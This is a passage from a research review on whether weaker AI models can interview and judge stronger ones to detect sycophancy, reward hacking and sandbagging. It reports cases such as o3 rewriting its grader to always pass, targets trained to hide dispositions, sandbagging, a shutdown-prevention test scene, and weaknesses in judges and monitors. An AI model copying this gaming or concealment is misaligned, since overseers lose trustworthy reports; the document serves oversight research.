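Petri had a similar effect. When Haiku could read summaries of 50 Petri conversations with the same target, it became better at finding models that give way to users who are wrong (41 of 64 interviews, compared with 17). This disposition often takes several turns of pressure to appear, and Petri's conversations are long. But Haiku's success with animal welfare fell from 60 to 37, and its overall rate fell to 30.9%. After reading the summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of these interviews it tested ideas borrowed from Petri, such as self-preservation.

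Haiku also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One target gets peppier as a conversation continues. The Petri summaries described this clearly, but Haiku took it for sycophancy. Another target fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool for reading the target's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but Haiku responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The researchers' explanation is that it is hard to think of the right hypothesis among so many, even though it is easy to check one against evidence.

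Mistakes like these also damage the rest of the interview, because an interviewer that has decided it is seeing sycophancy will ask about sycophancy next. A typical Petri interview avoids some of this because the seed specifies what to look for, but that also means it will mostly find things somebody already suspected.

### What this implies for a weaker interviewer

Haiku missed almost two thirds of the planted dispositions in conversation, even though it was more capable than its targets. A weaker interviewer would have the same difficulty finding situations that reveal a disposition, plus any difficulty caused by the target's greater ability. If a weaker interviewer has only talked to the target and reports nothing unusual, that is weak evidence that the target has no unusual dispositions.

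A weaker interviewer wouldn't necessarily do much worse. The improvement from 35.5% to 58.0% didn't require a stronger model, because Haiku itself wrote the extra prompts. A cheaper interviewer can also try more situations for the same money. Suppose a strong interviewer picks a revealing situation 4% of the time and a weak one 2%, but the weak one costs a tenth as much. Ten attempts by the strong interviewer would have a 34% chance of finding at least one revealing situation. For the same price, the weak one could make a hundred attempts and have an 87% chance. This works only if the weak interviewer has some chance of thinking of the right situation. If the right situation involves posing as an Anthropic researcher, and the weak interviewer would never think of doing that, more attempts won't help.

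The success rates could also be too high, because a disposition instilled by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that develops by accident. The targets had learned not to confess, but there is no sign that they worked out the interviewer's aims and planned around them, as a stronger model might. On the other hand, Haiku's task may have been harder than a developer's, because a developer usually has some idea of what to look for and Haiku had none.

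### Giving the interviewer something to work with

A developer can make up for some of an interviewer's weaknesses by giving it information. Slater and colleagues let some interviewers look through a real codebase (the files of a software project) for inspiration. Others could read records of how the same target had behaved on an established test of similar behaviour, along with the abstract of the paper that introduced the test. The table gives average reward-hacking scores, each from about 20 interviews.

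| Interviewer and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Test records and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |
| Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |

The abstract and the records of the target's past behaviour together raised the scores of all four pairs by at least three points. Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract. That one paragraph describes how to provoke reward hacking by setting coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that the target can pass only by cheating. Knowing which situation brings out a disposition seems to have helped more than knowing the target's past behaviour. The same kind of knowledge predicts accuracy in human judges.

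The increase disappeared when the team used five scenario descriptions from an earlier study. Those descriptions already tell the interviewer to set an impossible test, which may be why adding the abstract didn't help. For sycophancy and harmful requests, neither kind of information had a consistent effect. So it is too early to say that descriptions help interviewers in general.

The codebase lowered reward hacking in the two pairs with Grok as the interviewer. The other two pairs had little room to fall because they already scored close to 1, the lowest possible. Slater and colleagues offer two explanations. The codebase may have tied the interviewer to a setting in which the trap was harder to build, or it may have made the scene more realistic, and targets may cheat less when the work looks real. Realism ratings rose in the two pairs where cheating fell, but this fits both explanations,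 since an interviewer that sticks closely to real files will also invent less. The codebase made the interviewer worse at its job if the first explanation is right, but corrected a misleadingly high score if the second is.

### Building a believable scene

The five scenario descriptions came from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), which measured realism by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from a Petri interview and one from real use, and asking which was the test. The realism win rate is how often the judge mistakes the interview for real use. Perfectly realistic interviews would score 50%, because the judge could only guess.

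Ordinary Petri interviews about reward hacking scored 4.6%, compared with 32.8% when the interviewer could copy from a library of real system messages, tool descriptions and codebases. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often either way. But Slater and colleagues got somewhat different results when they tried the same scenarios and library on other targets, finding less cheating in three of their four pairs. The effect of realism on behaviour may depend on the target.

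For a few harmless coding tasks, Kissane and colleagues also replaced the interviewer, Sonnet 4.5, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 and then with the larger Opus 4.5. Opus built more realistic scenes than Haiku throughout, and the library helped both. Their usual target was Sonnet 4.5, so Haiku was probably interviewing a stronger model. If so, this may be the closest anyone has come to directly testing a weaker interviewer, but they measured how realistic the scenes were, not whether the interviewer could draw out a disposition.

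Supplying real material can't make an implausible scene believable. In one scene, the target learns that someone is about to shut it down, and it has a chance to prevent this. The win rate with the library was close to zero. More detailed and realistic instructions raised it to 15.0% without the library and only 19.3% with it.

Better wording has the same limit. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving the interviewer a second model that imitates real users' messages. The win rate for the first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to the maximum, but the win rate for the whole conversation did not improve. The judge criticized unrealistic users less often, but still flagged that the conversation tested something harmful and followed a neat story. In a sycophancy interview, for example, it rated people in a mental health crisis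 as unlikely to probe the model so methodically.

Keeping a story realistically messy over thirty turns takes planning, which is probably harder for a weak interviewer than writing one good message. A person can do some of this planning beforehand. For Petri's second version, Anthropic rewrote the instructions for many scenes, adding names, places and background so that the interviewer had less to invent. It also added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the interviewer to rewrite before the target sees them. On Claude models, the rewritten instructions alone reduced the target's stated suspicion that it was being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%.

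After the changes, several targets took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that the opportunities to misbehave had become so subtle that some targets missed them. A target that misses an opportunity gets the same good score as one that resists it, so greater realism can make the evidence worse.

### Do adaptive questions beat fixed ones?

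If adaptive questions were no better than fixed ones, a weak interviewer could read from a list and lose very little. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested whether adaptive questions are better, with a model interviewing people.

A DeepSeek model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked ten questions about fixed areas of life, then three to five follow-ups based on the person's own words. Afterwards, the participants answered 25 questions about what they would do in moral and social dilemmas. GPT-5 then tried to predict these answers from the interview transcripts. Twenty-six participants also answered four follow-ups that were the same for everyone, on subjects such as a time they broke one of their own rules.

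For those 26 people, GPT-5 got 40.2% of the answers right with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +4 percentage points, so a large advantage for adaptive questions is unlikely. The fixed follow-ups were also at a slight disadvantage because they drew shorter answers.

But an hour of general conversation didn't help GPT-5 predict people's answers to these dilemmas, whichever kind of question was used, so the experiment is only weak evidence that adapting the questions is pointless. Across all 46 people, GPT-5 was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the most popular answer would have scored 40.7%.

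Su and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, review 453 wrong predictions to find out why they were wrong. It attributed only 7% to GPT-5's reasoning. In 85%, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the others. Someone may say at length that they value loyalty, for instance, without revealing whether they would report a friend who had cheated in an exam. Because knowing the right answers could have influenced this review, Opus also went through the transcripts without them. It found relevant evidence about half the time, but the option this evidence favoured was the person's choice in only 35% of cases, compared with 48% for the most popular answer.

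The paper's title claims that interviews elicit traits, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5 made two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular but coarse classification into 16 personality types. One of the two was right for 54% of people with the adaptive follow-ups, compared with 33% without any follow-ups. This improvement may have come from asking more questions rather than from adapting them, and GPT-5's estimates of the Big Five traits hardly improved.

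Su and colleagues suggest asking about situations much closer to the decision in question. An interviewer can stage such situations for a model. Similarly, in *AuditBench*, large batches of varied prompts often revealed more than a conversation that developed turn by turn, although long conversations helped with a disposition that appears under sustained pressure. A weak interviewer might therefore begin with a wide range of prepared situations and adapt only when one produces something odd.

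### Guiding an interviewer without scripting it

An interviewer can be given guidance instead of a fixed list of questions or complete freedom. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), a model conducted psychiatric interviews and chose all its own questions. It had a private notepad for evidence, unanswered questions and a plan for the next few turns. It could also consult the World Health Organization's descriptions of mental disorders and 60 short pieces of expert advice, such as using shorter questions with a guarded patient. A second model, also given guidance, then made the diagnosis from the transcript. In the comparison version, both models had only plain instructions.

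A model played each patient, using a detailed profile based on a real, anonymised case. The profile specified which facts the patient would volunteer, which they would mention only if asked, and which they would hold back at first. The researchers therefore knew the diagnosis and controlled how hard the evidence was to draw out.

They tested four models on 53 of these patients, and each model did both the interviewing and the diagnosing. The table shows how often the first diagnosis matched the psychiatrist's. Each patient accounts for about 1.9 percentage points.

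| Model | No guidance | Guided interview only | Guided diagnosis only | Both guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.6% | 83.0% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3% | 64.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.2% | 71.7% | 67.9% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.2% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 75.5% |

Luna is a cheaper model than Terra, and the researchers ran it without step-by-step reasoning, but with guidance it did slightly better than Terra did without guidance. Terra probably also played the patients. If so, Luna was questioning a stronger model, although the role of a cooperative patient gives little call for outwitting the interviewer.

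The table also separates the effects of better interviews and better diagnosis. For Terra and the DeepSeek models, most of the improvement came from better interviews. For Luna, it came mainly from better diagnosis. Guiding Luna's interviews helped with only one more patient when its diagnosis was unguided, but with three more when the diagnosis was guided too. The numbers are tiny, but this is what one would expect if a weak judge was failing to use evidence that the interview had drawn out.

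The researchers had used these 53 patients while developing the system, so the results may overstate how well it works. On 81 new patients, tested only with Terra, the guided version was right for 49 (60.5%) and the plain version for 42 (51.9%), a difference that could well be due to chance.

Mohammadi and colleagues then had the two versions interview 101 real people, and two psychologists read the transcripts. The guided version agreed with the psychologists about whether to suggest a diagnosis in 79.6% of cases, and the plain version in 65.4%. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3 to +31 percentage points. The psychologists thought the guided version had better rapport but asked slightly less thorough diagnostic questions (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5).

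Neither psychologist interviewed anyone, so they had only the evidence the model had drawn out. If the model never asked a depressed person whether they had also had weeks of unusual energy and little sleep, both it and the psychologists might miss a bipolar disorder, and this would count as agreement.

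## Can a weaker model judge what an interview has drawn out?

Researchers can test judging on its own by giving different judges the same transcripts. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax's models. They point out that replacing the judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same.

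Judge models can disagree a great deal. In *Evaluative Fingerprints*, Nasser had nine of them score 120 items three times each. Each judge was consistent with itself, but agreement between judges was close to zero (0.042 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa). A simple classifier could identify the judge from the scores alone 77% of the time. Running one judge repeatedly will therefore give consistent scores, but another judge might consistently give different ones.

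### When a stronger judge reads the same answers

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) tested whether a stronger judge reaches a different verdict on sycophancy. Five models answered questions about cause and effect that each contained a trap. In an invented example, employees who took a wellness course are off sick less often, but perhaps because healthier employees signed up for it. A critic then challenged each answer, and the model could change it. Two judges, GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2, assessed the same answers from before and after the challenge.

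Chang and Geng measured the share of right answers that a model dropped, and also calculated

sycophancy ratio = (right answers dropped) / (wrong answers corrected)

A model was labeled "sycophantic" if it dropped more than 25% of its right answers and had a ratio above 1. It was "volatile" if it exceeded only the 25% limit, "cautious" if it exceeded only the ratio limit, and "discerning" if it was below both.

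| Model | Dropped, GPT-4o judging | Dropped, GPT-5.2 judging | Ratio, GPT-4o judging | Ratio, GPT-5.2 judging | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.4% | 12.7% | 0.51 | 0.28 | Discerning with both |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.1% | 33.3% | 0.49 | 1.55 | Discerning, then sycophantic |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.6% | 17.2% | 0.80 | 1.23 | Discerning, then cautious |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 50.8% | 0.77 | 1.19 | Volatile, then sycophantic |
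| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 34.8% | 1.18 | 2.14 | Sycophantic with both |

The paper's text says that three models came out as sycophantic when the stronger judge rated them, but its figures show only two. Only Claude had looked discerning under the weaker judge.

Chang and Geng conclude that weaker judges hide sycophancy that stronger ones expose. The figures for Claude suggest a slightly different explanation. The ratios and the net number of corrections imply that the two judges counted nearly the same number of right answers dropped (29 for GPT-4o and 31 for GPT-5.2). But GPT-4o credited Claude with correcting 59 wrong answers, and GPT-5.2 with only 20. GPT-5.2 also marked only 93 of Claude's first answers as right, compared with GPT-4o's 170. If both judges read the same answers, as the paper says, the stronger one mainly applied a stricter standard for causal reasoning. GPT-4o may have detected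 capitulation correctly and still reached the wrong verdict because it overrated the answers.

The study has other limits. Chang and Geng describe 1,000 cases, but the counts for GPT-4o as judge come from 226, each with a polite and an authoritative challenge. With GPT-5.2 judging, Claude's 51 changes of mind were 31 losses and 20 gains, a difference that could be due to chance. Chang and Geng also assume, without showing, that the stronger judge is more accurate. The models are also old, and GPT-4o was roughly a match for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and well ahead of GPT-3.5. The study therefore shows that a better judge can reverse a verdict, but not what happens when the judge is much weaker than the target.

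A model's general capability doesn't reliably predict how well it judges, either. In July 2026, Apollo Research compared how well models scored the severity of agents' misbehaviour from 1 to 10. It listed some models as rarely useful on their own because other models strictly dominated them. The list included small models such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, but also the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

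### Adding a critic

A weak judge might do better if another model pointed out where to look. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with a form of debate. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as critic, then explains why it agrees or disagrees. A weaker model reads the whole exchange and judges whether the solution is right. In the comparison version, called consultancy, the judge sees only the proposer's side. The strong model never has to defend an answer it considers wrong, because that would make the comparison unfair.

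The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. To score the judges, Elasky and colleagues used

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

They calculated F1 once for identifying right solutions and once for identifying wrong ones, then averaged the two. Accuracy alone can overrate a judge that approves solutions indiscriminately. If 65% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 65% accurate, but its F1 is 0.79 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, an average of 0.39. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes judges whose high accuracy hides this kind of indiscriminate approval.

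The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone and how many points (out of 100) debate added to the judge's average F1.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
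| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from no effect, and the third gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. But debate worked across the widest gap in the table, where the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight. Where debate helped, most judges became less willing to accept wrong solutions, though Opus 4.5 had been too sceptical and mainly became more willing to accept right ones. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost no benefit.

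According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic fails to help when it is no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, or when the judge just summarises what the critic says instead of checking it. In a review of correct verdicts, the three judges that benefited from a critic had done their own checking in at least 91% of debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one. The study covers only five pairs of models, so this explanation is a plausible hypothesis rather than a rule, and the more capable judges may be better in other ways.

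Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will also help with less clear-cut judgements, but they didn't test it. Debate might help when the critic's objection points to something the judge can check. For example, a critic of a computer program can supply an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through it. In the blood-pressure interview, a critic could object that the target gave up the paired test in its third reply although the user had offered no good reason. The judge can check what the third reply says, but a judge who doesn't know the statistics would have to take the critic's word on whether the user's reason was good, much as gpt-oss-20B did. If the critic says that the target "was only trying to please", the judge has nothing specific to look up.

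Choosing the critic is also harder. The judges that benefited ended up about as accurate as their critics, so a judge that relies on a biased critic is likely to inherit the bias. If the critic is a copy of the target, it may share the disposition being assessed and treat flattery as ordinary politeness. If the target is hiding something on purpose, its copy might also help to hide it.

### Judging without an answer key

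Elasky and colleagues could measure the benefit of debate because they knew which solutions were right. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) observes that correct answers are difficult and expensive to obtain for open-ended judgements, and that many benchmarks therefore use judge models to test judge models. A judge can then score well by sharing the mistakes of the models that grade it.

*EigenBench* (2025) tries to manage without an answer key. Several models respond to the same situations and judge one another's responses against a written constitution. Each model's weight as a judge depends on how well the others rate its behaviour:

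t_j = Σ t_i × s_ij

Here t_j is the weight of model j, and s_ij is the share of judge i's trust that goes to model j. The calculation solves for weights that satisfy this equation for every model at once. It assumes that a model that follows the constitution well is also a good judge of whether others do. This is somewhat plausible, since good judges of personality tend to be agreeable and well adjusted.

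But a shared bias can look like good judgement. Suppose two models both like gushing replies, so each gives 90% of its trust to the other and 10% to a third, blunter model. The blunt model splits its trust equally between the other two. Each gushing model then gets about 45% of the weight and the blunt one gets about 9%, even if only the blunt one has read the constitution correctly.

### Recovering an assigned personality

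Researchers can check judgments of character by assigning a model a personality and asking judges to identify it. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) created seven fictional people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Each had a profile covering ten traits, including extraversion, resilience and reactance (a tendency to resist being told what to do). Four models each played all seven people in conversations with an adviser, played by GPT-4.1. The same four models then read the dialogues without the profiles and rated each trait from 1 to 5.

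The judges' average ratings correlated with the assigned levels at 0.69 to 0.78, depending on which model had played the part. As a control, Fonseca and colleagues repeated the conversations without the personality descriptions, keeping each person's age, gender and situation. The correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.41, so some of the judges' accuracy had come from guessing what a person of that age, gender and situation would be like.

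The judges could put people in roughly the right order on a trait, but were worse at telling whether a given person was low, medium or high. When GPT-4.1 played the parts, the average rating fell in the correct third of the scale 63% of the time, compared with 53% in the control, and the confidence intervals overlap. The order is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is more sycophantic than the last one, but a developer with a fixed limit for release needs to know the level.

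The judges agreed more on some traits than on others. The reliability of a single judge was 0.87 for the three Big Five traits in the study, but 0.53 for people's confidence in their ability to cope and 0.49 for reactance. Extraversion can show in every message a person writes, while reactance may not appear until the adviser gets bossy. Over the same transcripts, GPT-4.1's ratings had an average correlation of 0.73 with the profiles, compared with 0.56 for Mistral-Medium's.

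These transcripts were probably easier to judge than a real interview with a model, because the models playing the parts were instructed to portray a personality and nobody told them to conceal it. Also, none of the judges was much weaker than those models.

### Does a structured transcript help the judge?

*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2025) tested how well o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, could predict clinicians' ratings of people at high risk of schizophrenia. The clinicians had rated 24 symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7. The model made its predictions from transcripts of other interviews held at the same visit. The main analysis used 374 semi-structured interviews and 238 open ones, all in English.

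| Measure | Semi-structured | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with clinicians' total score | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Agreement on total score (intraclass correlation) | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Average predicted total (clinicians' average: 38) | 36 | 28 |
| Ratings within one point, for the median symptom | 84% | 88% |

The model did better with semi-structured interviews on the first three measures. It rated people in open interviews as healthier than they were, probably because it marked symptoms as absent when nobody had asked about them.

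The last measure, which seems to favour open interviews, is very lenient. A total of 38 over 24 symptoms is an average of 1.6, so most symptoms were absent or very mild. A judge that rated every symptom 1 would be within one point whenever the true rating was 1 or 2, so it would score well on this measure while missing everyone who was seriously ill.

Structure helped with symptoms that patients describe, such as guilt, but not with those that clinicians observe, such as odd mannerisms. This is probably because questions can get a patient to talk about guilt, but a transcript leaves out how the patient moves. The two kinds of interview also varied in length, and not everyone had both, so structure may not account for the whole difference. In 129 interviews in other languages, the correlations were almost equal (0.54 and 0.53).

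Chen and colleagues also found two ways to give the judge information it lacked. At first, o3-mini couldn't reliably list the scale's 24 symptoms, so they gave it the manual. They then looked at 153 people with at least two visits. Given only the latest transcript, the model predicted the latest score less accurately than simply repeating the previous score would have. When it was also given the previous transcript and its score, its typical error was 6.3 points, compared with 7.2 for repeating the old score. Adding the previous transcript without its score did not help. An example of how clinicians used the scale seems to have helped the model more than extra evidence did. A developer could likewise show a weak judge some transcripts that experts had already scored.

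### The judge's own character

A judge's own values may also affect how it reads a transcript. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) gave the same stories to models trained to have different characters and found that the judge's character shifted its scores. Similarly, even if two judges notice everything in a conversation, one trained to be warm might see kindness in a target's praise for a poor business plan, while a blunter one might see sycophancy.

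Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found a related bias in judges of persuasive writing. A bare assertion that matched what a judge had learned to believe scored 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness and beat well-made arguments for the opposite view, even when judges were told to assess only the rhetoric. Training a model on a fictional character reproduced the bias. The judges often noticed that the argument they favoured was weak but inflated its score anyway. In a character assessment, a judge's description of what the target did may therefore be more accurate than its score.

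The evidence on whether judges favour their own model or family is mixed. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and sometimes increased it. Garg found only a slight preference for the judge's own character or family. In the study of assigned personalities, judges were slightly more accurate about conversations in which their own model had played the part (0.69 against 0.65), but the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o had the worst sycophancy ratio of the five models in *RAudit* even when it judged itself. These studies measure different things. A judge could mark its own family's transcripts more generously without reading them any more accurately.

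In Garg's experiment, belonging to the same family as the author didn't help a judge recognise the author's character, although Garg mentions earlier research in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. The result removes one argument for choosing a judge from the target's family, that it might understand the target better. Anthropic chose such a judge when it had Sonnet 4.6 score Mythos Preview's defences.

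### Reading agents' logs

Developers also use judges to read the transcripts of agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. After a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, METR, which evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on having models help it examine about 1,300 transcripts. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR warned that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A judge of character could make the same mistake by accepting the target's explanation of why it gave in.

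Hall and Thompson then ran a pilot study on MALT, an earlier METR collection of logs in which human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour. They set the judges to wrongly flag 5% of the logs without misbehaviour. At that setting, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide an ability.

Some of the reward hacking was easy to recognise. Every judge caught OpenAI's o3 rewriting the function that graded its work so that it would always pass, and o3 had noted in its reasoning that the scorer would now treat every submission as correct. The sandbagging was mostly artificial, since METR had told models to sabotage their tasks and edited the instructions out of their reasoning. A model that sandbags unprompted may leave fewer or different clues.

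Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a problem, because most logs contain no misbehaviour. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Hall and Thompson think such judges are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not where it is vital to catch nearly every case. Their best results also come from the strongest judges, which mostly read logs from older agents, so a judge weaker than the agent might do considerably worse. A stronger judge wasn't always available, though, because Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs.

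### Which judgements suit a weaker judge?

A judge doesn't always need to know the right answer to spot an error. In another part of *RAudit*, Llama 3.3 added 20 and 25, got 45, and then answered 50 to agree with the user. GPT-4o, checking the work without the answer key, only had to notice that the answer contradicted the sum. It couldn't help where a model's reasoning was consistent but mistaken, and 51 of the causal cases stayed wrong after every attempt at correction.

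Saying exactly what has gone wrong takes more expertise. The checker in *RAudit* was right 86% of the time when it blamed a hidden common cause, but only 33% of the time when it blamed selection bias and 15% when it blamed feedback loops. In *AuditBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly mistook peppiness for sycophancy.

Long lists of questions also make judges miss things. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply that told a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks, without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but not when the rule was part of a long document. All the models tested became less consistent as the list of rules grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. Clearer rules and extra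 training helped, but telling the models to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. Petri has 38 built-in dimensions, so a judge that scores them all in one pass may have the same problem.

A developer could therefore break a verdict into smaller questions and ask them one at a time. For the user with the wrong statistical test, they might be:

| Question | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
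| Did the target change its recommendation? | Two quotations from the target |
| Did the user give a new reason in between? | The user's messages |
| Did the reason justify the change? | Some knowledge of statistics |
| Did the target give in to please the user? | Other conversations to compare |

A weaker model can probably answer the first two well, because the evidence is explicit and in one place, and a simple program can confirm that the quotations are genuine. It will do badly on the third unless someone supplies the missing knowledge, as Chen and colleagues did with the manual. The fourth concerns a motive that the target may never state, so even a strong judge could only infer it from a pattern, such as the target giving in only to users with a doctorate.

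When a weak judge reports bad behavior, its verdict is also easier to check than when it reports none. If it flags the target's third reply for giving in without a reason, anyone who knows statistics can read that reply and decide whether they agree. But no quotation can show that a thirty-turn conversation contains no sycophancy, so checking that verdict requires rereading the whole conversation.

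## How can the errors of a weak interviewer be measured and reduced?

The easiest way to improve an unreliable interview is to repeat it and average the scores. The Spearman–Brown formula, which is also used for averaging human raters, gives the reliability of the average as k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of interviews and r is the reliability of one. If r is 0.4, the average of four interviews has a reliability of 1.6 / 2.2, or about 0.73. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a model's results also need to be stable across its versions, which repeating the interview with one version can't show.

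Higher reliability brings only a limited gain in accuracy. Suppose that one interview's score correlates 0.28 with the target's real disposition, which is the correlation Barrick's interviewers achieved with applicants' self-ratings. The average of k interviews then correlates

0.28 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

| Interviews | Reliability | Correlation with the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
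| 4 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The limit is 0.28 / √0.4, or about 0.44. Unlimited interviews would raise the chance of correctly ranking two randomly chosen targets from 59% to 65%.

The limit is so low because most of the variation that recurs from one interview to the next doesn't come from the disposition. A reliability of 0.4 means that 40% of the variation in single-interview scores recurs. The disposition accounts for only 0.28², or 8%, so the other 32% must come from something else, such as an interviewer that always mistakes enthusiasm for flattery. Averaging removes the 60% that doesn't recur but leaves this 32%. If the disposition accounted for everything that recurred, a single interview's score could correlate with it as highly as √0.4, or 0.63. Lane's *Measurement* gives this square root as the ceiling on the correlation between a test and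 anything else.

### Copies share their mistakes

The psychometrician Sijtsma and a co-author proved that a test's reliability approaches 1 as the test gets longer, provided the errors are uncorrelated. Interviewers that are copies of one model break this condition if the aim is to learn the target's real disposition. They have the same weights, so if one copy lacks the knowledge of when to use a paired statistical test, they all lack it. Random sampling changes how each copy words its questions, but a hundred copies could all make up an objection to the paired test that happens to be reasonable, and all mistake the target's agreement for sycophancy.

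*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, separates these kinds of error. Some prompts and some models consistently favour particular responses, and these effects stay the same however many times a researcher runs the same model with the same prompt. For interviews, a simplified version is

error = A / interviewers + B / scenarios + C / interviews

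where A is the variation from particular interviewers misreading particular targets, B is the variation from particular scenarios suiting particular targets, and C is the noise in a single interview. The formula leaves out errors peculiar to one interviewer in one scenario, which repetition can't remove either.

Suppose the recurring 32% consists of 20% from the interviewer and 12% from the scenario. A hundred interviews with one interviewer and one scenario leave an error of 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.006, and their average correlates only 0.44 with the disposition. If the developer divides the same hundred interviews among four interviewers and five scenarios, the error falls to 0.05 + 0.024 + 0.006, and the correlation rises to about 0.7.

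The second figure assumes that different models make independent errors, which judge models don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes they were worth was

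9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Adding more such judges can't make a panel worth more than about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.39). When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. On all three sets of questions, the panel did about the same as its best member or worse (the largest advantage was 0.2 percentage points). A panel may still be sensible if a developer doesn't know which judge is best, since Kohli mentions earlier research in which panels beat the average judge.

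If interviewers' errors correlated as strongly as judges' errors do, dividing the hundred interviews among four interviewers would give a correlation of about 0.6 instead of 0.7. Interviewers might vary more than judges, because Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol drew very different amounts of cheating from the same targets. But choosing models from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, and that more accurate judges didn't necessarily make more independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge built for making decisions.

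*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calls adding more test questions "futile" against one component of evaluation error. It also points out that researchers can't estimate a study's noise if they run each combination only once.

### Finding the error rate

A developer can't discover a judge's mistakes just by checking how consistent its scores are. In an experiment from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 read short answers to science questions and decided which of ten points on a checklist each answer contained. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. A standard measure of reliability, based on how consistently the ten verdicts rank the answers, was 0.52 for both Haiku's verdicts and the correct ones.

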